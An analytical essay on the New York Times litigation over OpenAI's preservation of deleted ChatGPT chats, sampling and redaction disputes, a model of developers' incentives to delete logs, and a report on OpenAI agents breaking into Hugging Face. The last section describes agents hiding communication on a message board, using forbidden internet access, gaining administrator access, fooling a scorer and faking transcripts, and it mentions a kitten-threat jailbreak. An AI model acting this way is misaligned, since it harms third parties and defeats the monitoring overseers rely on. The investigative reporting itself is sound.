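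In March OpenAI told the publishers how many consumer chats it had deleted since the lawsuit began. On 30 April Judge Stein ordered every party to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, but he expressly left the dispute about chat logs open. The publishers emailed OpenAI the same day to ask whether it would now stop deleting chats, and OpenAI replied that it was already taking reasonable steps. On 7 May the publishers' lawyers, Rothwell Figg, took the dispute back to court with their *Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter* (2025), which has the emails attached.

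Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". It applied from then on, even if a user asked OpenAI to delete a chat or a privacy law might require it to. Wang issued the order mainly because OpenAI had still not told her whether it had taken steps to set deleted chats aside, or would do so without an order, and because the publishers' new figures suggested that there were many deleted chats.

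OpenAI had not yet answered the publishers' latest letter, and it quickly asked Wang to reconsider. She refused in her second *Order* (2025), dated 16 May. By then OpenAI had said it was taking the steps it could to comply, which settled her question about whether it was able to. She said the relevance and proportionality of the deleted chats were open questions and scheduled a hearing on them for 27 May.

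OpenAI therefore had to keep the chats before Judge Wang had decided whether keeping them was proportionate. If she had waited, deletion would have continued while the two sides argued, and she could not have restored the deleted chats.

### Whether deleted chats differ from kept ones

Nobody could read the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI kept in the ordinary course of business, so both sides expected their experts to work from a sample. The two sides disagreed about whether the chats users delete resemble the ones they keep. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were more likely to delete those chats. Wang had raised the same possibility in January, when she imagined a user who gets *Times* articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything.

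OpenAI called this speculation. It said the publishers had not identified a single outside user who had obtained their articles this way, let alone one who had then deleted the chat. The publishers had produced their examples by manipulating the model, in one case by threatening to murder a kitten unless it completed an article word for word. A lawyer for the *Times* had conceded that one set of examples did not show how an average person uses ChatGPT. The publishers estimated that only 0.006% of the chats they wanted preserved might be relevant to their claims.

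The publishers could hardly name such a user, because OpenAI held the logs. But they could have looked for similar cases in a sample of the chats OpenAI had kept, and according to OpenAI, they took almost six months to propose a sampling method.

The 0.006% figure supports both sides. It means OpenAI would store about 16,700 irrelevant chats for each one that might matter, almost all from people with no connection to the case. But OpenAI also told the court that it held more than 60 billion conversation records. If the same share applied to them, about 3.6 million would be relevant, which is a lot of evidence in a copyright case.

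OpenAI's other main argument was that the chats it already had were more than enough for a representative sample. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but not the bias that arises when users delete one kind of chat more often than others. Suppose 100 chats in every million evade a paywall, and users delete half of those but only 10% of the rest. The remaining chats would show a rate of about 56 per million instead of 100, and reading a billion of them wouldn't fix the error. If users delete both kinds equally often, the remaining chats show the right rate and the order adds very little.

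To find out, OpenAI proposed drawing one random sample from the chats it ordinarily keeps and another from those chats combined with the ones it would otherwise delete. It would remove identifying details from both samples and let the experts compare them. The samples would have to be large. With the invented figures above, two samples of 100,000 chats would contain about six and ten relevant chats respectively, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Samples of a million would probably be large enough to show whether the difference was real.

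The test also needs deleted chats, so OpenAI would have to stop deleting them for a while before anyone could run it. As part of the proposal, OpenAI wanted the publishers to agree to have the order lifted, but they refused. At the hearing on 27 May, Wang endorsed the test and told OpenAI to submit a detailed plan, but left the order in force in the meantime.

Her order could do little about the user she had imagined in January. If he heard about the lawsuit in early 2024 and deleted his chats, they were gone more than a year before she made it. MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In* reports that the publishers, in their reply to OpenAI, complained that it had added filters after the lawsuit began that made their articles harder to extract. If so, the chats from before the filters were the most valuable, and an order that applied only from May 2025 could not recover any that had been deleted.

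### Promises to users, privacy law and cost

OpenAI argued that people confide in ChatGPT because they trust the company's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. In its letter of 14 May, it gave the example of a user who wants to delete a conversation about a relative's health or immigration status, a request OpenAI could not honour under the order. OpenAI added that the order complicated its compliance with privacy laws around the world. European law, for example, does not accept an American court order as a sufficient reason to store someone's data.

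The publishers answered that no data was leaving OpenAI. They also pointed out that OpenAI's privacy policy had always made deletion subject to any legal duty to keep data. The second point is a good reply to the complaint about broken promises, but a stored copy could still be stolen or demanded by another court, even in a locked system.

OpenAI compared the order to forbidding every Gmail user to delete any email because some emails might contain copied articles. The comparison conveys how many innocent people the order affected. But unlike Google, which doesn't write its users' emails, OpenAI generated the replies in each chat, and the publishers alleged that some of those replies infringed their copyrights.

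OpenAI told the court that preserving everything for all its products would take months of engineering time and require it to rebuild parts of its data systems. The public copy of its brief blacks out the cost, so outsiders can't judge whether it was large for a company of OpenAI's size. The publishers thought the burden was overstated, since OpenAI already kept tens of billions of chats. By the time OpenAI objected on 3 June 2025, Wang had also reduced the burden by clarifying that the order required only what the company had already managed to do, which was to keep the text of prompts and answers from its consumer chatbot and its API.

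An order limited to chats that mention the publishers' articles would have intruded on far fewer people. OpenAI said it had no tool to pick out and preserve only those chats. It could run simple text searches on the last 30 days of conversations, but it stored older ones in a compressed form that it could not search. The way OpenAI had built its storage was part of the reason the order was so broad. A developer that could find relevant chats quickly would have a better chance of persuading a judge to issue a narrower order.

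Earlier rulings gave some support to both sides. In 2024 a federal court in California declined to punish TikTok for keeping to a two-week retention period during a lawsuit, given the cost, the privacy concerns and TikTok's offer of sampled data. The publishers relied on *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a 2007 case about the file-sharing site TorrentSpy, where the court found that keeping server logs would not be an undue burden. OpenAI cited *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008) because the judge refused to make YouTube hand over users' private videos, but he also ordered YouTube to hand over its records of who had watched what.

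OpenAI also accused the publishers of waiting too long to object. It had told the *Times*' lawyers about its deletion practices in February 2024, and they first objected that December. The publishers said they had learned of the practices only in November. They also suggested that changes in the volume of deletions coincided with events in the lawsuit, which OpenAI denied in a sworn statement. The public versions of these filings omit the figures and OpenAI's explanation, so nobody outside the case can check either account.

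The *Times* also had reasons to value short retention. When it became an OpenAI customer in June 2023, its contract prevented OpenAI from keeping some of its conversations. Wang's *Opinion & Order* (2025) records that OpenAI later asked for the logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool used at the *Times*, and alleged that the newspaper had failed to preserve some of them. Wang refused the request in September 2025 because the logs were neither relevant nor proportionate to the needs of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025). The result is defensible, since the lawsuit concerns what OpenAI did with the articles, but it shows that limits based on relevance and proportionality can protect only one side's logs.

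### Judge Stein's review

In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI asked Judge Stein to cancel the order. He could do so only if it was "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", so he did not have to decide whether he would have made it himself. After hearing both sides on 26 June, he rejected the objection and gave his reasons aloud in court, according to MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025).

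Press accounts give part of the judge's reasoning. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Ars Technica's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that he also noted that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. Millions of people lost the ability to erase their conversations because the judge could reasonably suspect a few of them of hiding infringement, though no one had proved the publishers' theory about who deletes chats.

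ChatGPT users were not separately represented in the case. Spark Innovations, a company that used ChatGPT, asked to join the lawsuit to protect its trade secrets, but Wang refused on procedural grounds. She also refused a user named Hunt, whose privacy questions she considered irrelevant to a copyright case, according to *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*. That left OpenAI to defend its users' privacy, which it did at length, but the deletions it defended might also have removed evidence against it.

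### Which products the order covered

OpenAI said the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and the API for customers without zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt, and Wang confirmed Enterprise's exemption at the hearing on 27 May.

A lawyer whose firm paid for ChatGPT Enterprise could therefore still have chats containing a client's secrets erased, but a client who asked about the same dispute on a free account could not.

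The publishers' theory applied poorly to the API. OpenAI deletes ordinary API logs after 30 days whatever they contain, so a business can't pick out an embarrassing one and ask OpenAI to remove it. OpenAI argued that the order made no sense for these logs and doubted that they were relevant at all, but Wang kept them in it. One argument for her decision is that, without an order, the experts could still have studied the billions of consumer chats that users had not deleted, but would soon have had no API logs to sample, because OpenAI's standard logs went back only 30 days.

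### Keeping chats and handing them over

The order only required OpenAI to keep the deleted chats and store them separately, but some press accounts treated it as if it gave the *Times* everyone's chats. Futurism, for example, wrote that the newspaper would "soon have access to all of OpenAI's user archives". OpenAI said that a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored chats, and only to meet legal obligations. Wang told OpenAI in May that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

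A separate order later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chats. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted and temporary chats, so it contains none of the deleted chats OpenAI kept under the May 2025 order.

### How the order ended

On 9 October 2025, the court approved the two sides' agreement to end OpenAI's duty to set aside newly deleted chats. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

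The table shows what this meant for a deleted chat on an ordinary consumer account.

| When and where the user deleted it | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2025, anywhere | Nothing under the order; its normal 30-day period ended before Wang acted |
| 1 June 2025, in Chicago | Keep it, even after the October agreement |
| 1 June 2025, in Lyon | Keep it until the agreement lifted the duty |
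| 1 November 2025, in either city | Nothing; its normal deletion rules applied again |

These examples assume that the user wrote and deleted the chat in the same place. The exception depends on where the request came from, not on the user's nationality or home address. If the woman from Lyon had used ChatGPT during a holiday in New York, OpenAI would have kept her deleted chat.

OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were. Most of the domains look like news sites, and some have British or Spanish addresses. The agreement doesn't include the publishers' reasons for choosing them, though the regional newspapers had complained about low-quality "pink-slime" news sites that publish machine-written articles. OpenAI had made a similar offer in May, to preserve the chats of particular accounts if the publishers could identify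 them. Compared with keeping everyone's deleted chats, the arrangement affects far fewer people, and each stored chat is probably more likely to contain copied articles.

The agreement left Rule 37(e) untouched, so the publishers can still ask for sanctions over chats that OpenAI deleted before the order.

For four and a half months, one judge overrode users' choices, OpenAI's policy and its privacy settings. She could do this only because the chats might help to decide a copyright claim, and that purpose still limits what anyone can do with them. Suppose a teenager in Chicago deleted his ChatGPT conversations in July 2025 and later harmed himself. OpenAI may still have the conversations, but the order gives his parents no right to read them. They would need their own legal claim, and they would have to act before the copyright case ends, because the order will then no longer stop OpenAI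 from deleting the chats.

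## The dispute over whether OpenAI obeyed the order

In July 2026, nine months after the court lifted most of the preservation order, the publishers accused OpenAI of disobeying it. They also alleged in their joint motion that OpenAI had misled Judge Wang for two years about which chats it could search (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI denies both accusations, and the motion appears to be undecided. The main evidence is an OpenAI employee's testimony, much of which is redacted in the public court papers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

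OpenAI responded in mid-August that it had not violated a preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material, Moreno (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's charge that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI also defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on producing evidence. It said the publishers had built their motion on routine practices in a heavily litigated case and mischaracterised events, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

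Some of the publishers' complaints, such as those about slow negotiations, look routine, but deleting chats that both sides had chosen as evidence would not be routine.

### Searchable for 30 days

OpenAI keeps its recent, searchable chats in "30-day tables", then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage.

The news plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer chats on at least 24 occasions after the *Times* sued in December 2023. They also allege that it destroyed nearly all of its API logs, and billions of chats that users had deleted or started with ChatGPT's history switched off. They had wanted OpenAI to search each month's chats for their articles before compressing or deleting those chats. OpenAI replied in January 2025 that it lacked the technology to do this.

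The publishers often complain of deletion and compression together, but only deletion makes chats unrecoverable. OpenAI later recovered millions of chats from compressed storage, though individual chats are hard to find there. In August 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who gave the court five sworn statements about the company's data, said he knew of no earlier effort to pull individual records out of the main offline store.

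Because OpenAI said it couldn't search the archive, the publishers had to accept a sample of 20 million chats. The archive held more than 60 billion records, so any one chat had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being in the sample. If 0.006% of chats were relevant, as the publishers had earlier estimated, the sample would contain about 1,200 relevant chats. That is enough to estimate how often ChatGPT copies news articles, but the sample would miss nearly every individual instance. Someone trying to prove what a chatbot told one unidentified user would almost certainly not find that chat in such a sample.

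### The fight over 20 million chats

The publishers first asked for 120 million chats. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its position in October 2025 and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works.

OpenAI said this would protect the users whose chats had nothing to do with the case. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million chats, and she then refused to reconsider. According to the publishers' motion, she said that OpenAI should not have paid to remove identifying details from all of the chats if it had never meant to hand them all over.

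OpenAI (2025) appealed to Judge Stein, arguing that disclosure on this scale violated the proportionality rule. Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). Lee explains that chats without copied articles still matter because OpenAI relies on fair use, a defence in American law that permits some unlicensed copying. That defence depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original, and ordinary chats may show whether people use ChatGPT instead of a newspaper.

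Stein found three protections for users sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order restricting what the parties could do with the evidence. He also gave the users' privacy less weight than that of people whose phones the government had tapped, because ChatGPT's users had chosen to give their words to OpenAI. That reading is harsh, since many of them had also relied on being able to delete their chats.

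The ruling avoided a serious problem with OpenAI's proposal. If OpenAI had selected the relevant chats, the publishers would have had to trust its search and could not have worked out for themselves how common copying was.

### Chats that OpenAI replaced

The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had deleted over a million of the selected chats, about 5%, before it came to extract them. OpenAI replaced them with other chats. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10% of the sample, or over two million chats. However, if the deletions were close to 5%, the two groups total only about 1.7 million chats, or 8.7%.

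The sample was supposed to come from chats that users had kept, but users could still delete chats after they were selected. OpenAI had argued in May 2025 that its users, not the company, decided which chats to delete. Such deletions may explain the missing million chats, but they are a weak excuse, because once both sides had agreed to use the chats as evidence, OpenAI had to keep them whatever the users wanted.

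Whether OpenAI also broke Wang's order depends on when the deletions happened. The publishers say they happened while the order was in force, but the period they describe runs from the agreement on the sample until OpenAI delivered it in December 2025. OpenAI's duty to set aside newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, so later deletions could breach its general duty to keep evidence without breaching the order.

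The publishers go further and claim that OpenAI considered complying with the order, decided it would be hard and took no steps. This is their summary of Monaco's testimony, and his own words are blacked out. The claim is difficult to reconcile with the October 2025 agreement, in which the publishers accepted that OpenAI would keep the chats it had already set aside. Yet if OpenAI had such a store, it should have contained any selected chats that users had deleted before 26 September. According to the publishers, OpenAI says it can't restore those chats.

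Replacing 8.7% of a sample may not distort it much. If the missing chats copied articles at twice the rate of the others, the sample would understate the true rate by about 8%. But the distortion could be far greater for one kind of chat. The publishers say the replacements left too few chats that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which ChatGPT fetches web pages to answer a question. If a million of the 20 million chats used it (a made-up figure) and the processing error affected only those, the sample would lose 73% of them, even though the replacements kept the total at 20 million.

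Because the total was unchanged, the substitution was harder to notice than a deletion would have been. If OpenAI had delivered 18.3 million chats, the publishers would have asked what had happened to the rest. Instead, they had to rely on OpenAI to tell them about the substitution. The figure of 731,402 comes from an email OpenAI's lawyers sent on 22 January 2026, five weeks after the company delivered the sample.

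### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the 20 million chats on 15 December 2025, after using an AI tool to black out about 19 billion pieces of text, an average of 950 per chat. It described the redactions as "intentionally robust". According to the publishers' motion, Wang called the number "mind boggling" and the data "unusable" at a hearing a month later. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. The publishers say this version still hides some of their own names and web domains, which hampers their searches.

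OpenAI had some reason to be cautious. Both judges expected it to remove identifying details, and OpenAI (2025) had warned in November that rushing this work would put users' privacy at greater risk. But if a tool masks the names of a senator, a town and a newspaper in a paragraph that ChatGPT copied from an article, an expert may no longer be able to match the paragraph to the original.

OpenAI could reverse this mistake because it still had the unmasked text, but the publishers lost more than five weeks near the end of the period for gathering evidence. Their case was unusually easy to make, since 950 redactions per chat is obviously too many. If a tool had masked only newspaper names, the judge might have taken longer to see the problem.

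### The chats OpenAI had already copied

OpenAI had other sets of chats from which it had already removed identifying details. The News Plaintiffs say these came from Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and block regurgitation, in which a model repeats text from its training data. They say the project began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and later assembled tens of millions of users' conversations.

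The table compares those sets with the agreed sample, going by the publishers' description.

| Set | Why OpenAI assembled it | Date | Chats that used fetched web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million chats | As evidence for the lawsuit | Chats from December 2022 to November 2024 | Included |
| 78 million chats | For Project Giraffe | Assembled by June 2023 | None |
| 10 million chats | For Project Giraffe | Not stated publicly | None |

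The publishers allege that OpenAI hid the 78 million chats while it told the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million. They had seen the word "Giraffe" in a list of search terms in June 2024. In 2025 they asked for several of the project's datasets, including one they believed contained an analysis of regurgitation in real users' chats. OpenAI's lawyers answered in June 2025 that this belief was "mistaken".

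When the publishers demanded the 78 million chats in early 2026, OpenAI objected that the chats came from the same body of data as the 20 million, did not represent ChatGPT's use as a whole and would be a massive burden to produce. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that on 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million chats, all from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. The number matches the 78 million and 10 million sets combined.

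Then, in an email of 18 May quoted in the motion, OpenAI said the 78 million chats had been available since April 2025 on a machine that the publishers could inspect. If so, OpenAI was wrong to complain about the burden of producing them, because it had already done the work. The publishers also had little chance of recognising the files without being told what they were, which shows that a custodian can technically disclose evidence while leaving it hidden among other material.

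The May 2025 order came too late to save chats that users had deleted before the filter existed. The March order partly makes up for this with 88 million early chats that OpenAI had kept for its own research. A chat that a user deleted in 2023 may therefore still exist in a de-identified set and be available for dozens of lawyers and experts to study.

### What OpenAI said it could search

In May 2025, Monaco swore that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of chats for specific content, even after decompressing them. He said the company would need to build a custom system to look for similar strings of words.

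The News Plaintiffs claim that three searches at other times prove this false. The weakest example is a search of the 30-day tables for a court-ordered test, because OpenAI had already acknowledged that it could run simple searches of recent chats. The plaintiffs also say that, soon after the *Times* sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the copied articles attached to the newspaper's complaint. Since those logs normally last 30 days, that search may have been equally simple. Even so, OpenAI had an advantage because it could search recent logs when it wanted to investigate an accusation, while the publishers could not search them for other examples before they expired.

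The Giraffe tools are the strongest evidence against Monaco's statement. If OpenAI's staff used them to look for newspaper text in 78 million chats, it is hard to see how he could say that no such mechanism existed. But what they searched for is blacked out in the public copy of the motion. OpenAI told the court in February 2026 that the Giraffe analysis addressed "a different question", though a closely related one. A tool that works on a prepared set of 78 million chats also might not work on tens of billions in compressed storage, so the publishers have not publicly shown that OpenAI could have searched its whole archive.

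Monaco's statement about removing personal details has a similar ambiguity. In August 2025 he said that 20 million records was far more than he had ever processed "using this API", meaning one particular tool. This could be true if OpenAI had processed the 78 million some other way. The publishers call such distinctions "hyper-technical". Even if the statement was accurate, readers would not have learned from it that OpenAI already had a much larger set ready.

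The publishers learned this only by questioning Monaco under oath. After Monaco's first session in January 2026, Wang ruled that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning and ordered a second session, which took place on 8 April.

Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to inspect and interpret the data. OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. The publishers' experts searched OpenAI's training data on machines that the company controlled. In November 2024 the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased the experts' programs and search results from one of these machines. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the *Times* had asked for a change to the machine, that the change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive, and that the newspaper only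 needed to run its searches again.

The publishers say the dispute over searches and logs took at least 14 motions and 11 hearings before this one. Very few people harmed by a chatbot could afford that much litigation.

### The test for lost evidence

The court also ordered a test of whether the deleted chats differed from the ones OpenAI had kept. OpenAI ran the test by searching its 30-day tables, which it had kept for longer than usual.

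News Plaintiffs describe the result in a passage that is entirely blacked out, so nobody outside the case can tell which side it favours. If the two groups of chats were alike, the publishers would struggle to show that deletion had hurt them.

Even a reassuring result would be limited, because the test could use only chats that still existed after the May 2025 order. Users may have deleted different kinds of chat in 2023, when ChatGPT was probably more likely to repeat an article, and OpenAI no longer has those chats.

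### The penalties the publishers want

The publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, though the publishers would still use them to show how ChatGPT works. They also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles, to bar OpenAI from disputing that finding, and to tell the jury to accept it. They want OpenAI to pay the legal and expert costs they blame on its conduct.

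Rule 37(e) allows its harshest penalties only for intentional loss, so the publishers rely first on Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying a court's order. They cite rulings that negligence can be enough for penalties under that rule. Judges applying it consider whether the breach was wilful, how long it lasted, whether the party had a warning and whether a milder penalty would work. A preservation order therefore has a practical advantage over the general duty to keep evidence, because the injured side may not have to prove intent.

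If the publishers prove that OpenAI replaced chats it should have kept, barring it from using the sample would be a fairly modest response. A finding of widespread copying would go much further. The publishers now have more than 100 million chats to examine. If those show widespread copying, the publishers hardly need the finding, and if they don't, assuming that the missing chats did would be a large step. The argument for a finding is stronger for chats that used fetched web pages, because the publishers' main evidence about those chats comes from the damaged sample.

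Wang has not said whether OpenAI broke her order. In February 2026 she told the parties there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with", according to the motion. In March she postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions, Bloomberg Law reported. After the July motion she told both sides to propose a timetable for their written arguments, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI's page on the lawsuit, with entries up to October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion.

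On 4 September OpenAI filed its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), asking Judge Stein to decide the news publishers' cases without a trial. If he does so before the sanctions dispute is resolved, he may have to decide how much weight to give the 20 million chats without knowing whether OpenAI was entitled to replace any of them.

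## Whether developers should decide which logs survive

Someone harmed by a single conversation usually lacks the means the news publishers had to challenge OpenAI over missing chats. By the time that person asks for the log, the developer has already decided whether to keep it, even though it may be the best evidence against the developer.

### The conflict of interest in numbers

The following model is an illustration with invented figures. It takes one type of log, such as the action logs of a particular agent, and asks whether a developer that considers only its own gains and losses would keep it. The developer gains B from using the log, for example to fix faults, and pays C in storage and privacy costs. There is a chance p that the log proves a fault, in which case the developer loses L in damages, fines and lost customers. It therefore keeps the log if:

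B − C − pL > 0

Other people benefit from the proof in ways that the developer's sum leaves out. A regulator can order a repair, for instance, and the next user escapes the same injury. If S is the value of the proof to everyone else, the public gains this much when the developer keeps the log:

B − C + pS

L is missing from the second formula because most of it is money the developer pays to other people, so the public as a whole neither gains nor loses it.

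Suppose B is 3, C is 1, p is 5%, L is 100 and S is 60.

| Choice | Developer's gain | Public's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the log | 3 − 1 − 5 = −3 | 3 − 1 + 3 = +5 |
| Delete it, with no penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Delete it, with an expected penalty of 4 | −4 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the developer deletes a log that the public would want it to keep. Good intentions may not change this, because even a developer that valued other people's benefit as highly as its own money would only break even by keeping the log.

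With an expected penalty of 4 for a missing log, the developer would keep the log, because deleting it would cost more. If the authorities notice a missing log only when it would have proved a fault, which happens 5% of the time, the fine would have to be 80 to produce that expected penalty.

A court can also presume that a lost record was unfavourable, which makes the developer pay roughly what the log would have cost it. Let r be the chance that a court does this when the deleted log would have proved a fault. Deleting then has an expected cost of rpL, so the developer keeps the log only if:

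r > 1 − (B − C)/(pL)

With these figures, r must be above 60%. The real chance is probably far lower, because Rule 37(e) allows that presumption only when the loss was intentional, and intent is hard to prove when logs were deleted on a fixed schedule.

Under this model, a developer might keep the logs of its reliable products and delete those of its dangerous ones. If the chance of proving a fault were 1% instead of 5%, the expected loss would fall to 1 and the developer would keep the log voluntarily. If it could read each log before deciding, it would do even better by keeping the harmless 95% and deleting the rest, which would leave a large archive showing no product failures.

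### One deletion policy, two motives

Suppose two developers delete their logs after 30 days. One runs a diary app whose users write about their affairs and illnesses. Keeping its logs would put users' privacy at serious risk, and the logs almost never show a fault, so deletion is the right choice for the developer and the public. The other runs an agent that makes payments. Its logs contain little intimate information but often show the agent sending money to the wrong person, and the developer deletes them because it fears lawsuits.

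Both companies can publish the same policy and say they chose it to respect users' privacy. That explanation wouldn't be false in either case, since all storage carries some privacy risk. A company may not even know which motive decided its policy. If its privacy lawyer and its litigation lawyer both recommend 30 days, nobody needs to ask which of them was more persuasive. OpenAI's privacy arguments in the copyright case may have been sincere even though they suited its interests as a defendant.

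Some facts would help an outsider guess whether a developer deletes logs to protect privacy or to limit its liability. A developer worried about privacy has no reason to refuse a customer who asks it to keep her own log for a year, and little reason to delete test logs that contain no customer's words. If a developer does either, or shortens its retention period just after an accident, liability becomes the more likely explanation.

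None of this would prove bad faith, but a rule about who controls logs shouldn't require such proof. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case even if no one has shown that she would be unfair.

### The developers' best case

A developer knows its systems better than any outsider, and raw logs are hard to read. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and behaviour of AI models, examined messages that OpenAI's agents had sent to each other. The researchers first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a joint project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. A court that received the messages with nobody to explain them could easily make the same mistake.

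Developers also need logs to repair their products, which raises B in the model. If the log were worth 10 to the developer instead of 3, the developer would keep it despite the risk of liability. The action logs of a developer's own test agents are probably valuable enough for the developer to keep, because they are very useful for research.

These are good reasons for a developer to hold logs and help others interpret them, but they don't justify letting it delete logs on its own authority. An airline's engineers may understand its aircraft better than accident investigators do, but the airline still can't wipe the flight recorder after a crash.

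The developers' remaining argument is their conduct. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records, found embarrassing incidents and published them. If developers do this reliably, their conflict of interest matters less than it does in the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI published a report on 26 August that contains several damaging admissions. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the message board again, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of Artifactory, a store of software packages that the agents shared.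 OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in began on 8 July.

OpenAI could reconstruct this because it had old records. Its timeline starts on 20 April, three months before it discovered its agents' role. If it had kept these logs for only 30 days, it would have lost everything from before 20 June, including the first message board. It also preserved the compromised server's storage on 5 July, before building a replacement. Later, it reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the main model involved.

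However, OpenAI had little chance of hiding the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. When the companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Hugging Face might well have identified OpenAI even if OpenAI had deleted every log.

OpenAI also chose what to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt the company gave the agents and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's account includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong forum commentary, criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning.

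OpenAI gave three researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research much more than it published. The table compares what OpenAI published with what the researchers could use.

| Material | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | One short quotation and one hypothetical example | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Agents' reasoning and actions | Summaries | About 1,300 transcripts |
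| Period | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, and mostly from 7 July |
| The main model | A description | No ability to run it |

### How far outsiders could check the logs

METR's researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to check whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. This time OpenAI used a simpler rule and selected the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the main message board.

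The researchers then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of agents that wrote a fifth of the messages, about 20 of the 100 would have had no identifiable author. The check worked because each message should appear both on the board and in a transcript. It couldn't reveal an agent that joined the attack without using the board, and OpenAI had supplied both sets of records.

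Some evidence was missing or unreliable even without interference from OpenAI. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been resetting themselves. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

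The two investigations reached different conclusions about why the agents attacked. According to OpenAI, they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the fix, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop an agent that already has them.

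They also differ on whether the agents had corrupted the logs. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found successful fakes in the roughly 7% of transcripts already mentioned, though all the fakes were small experiments. The two statements may refer to different logs, but METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably conclude that the transcripts were intact.

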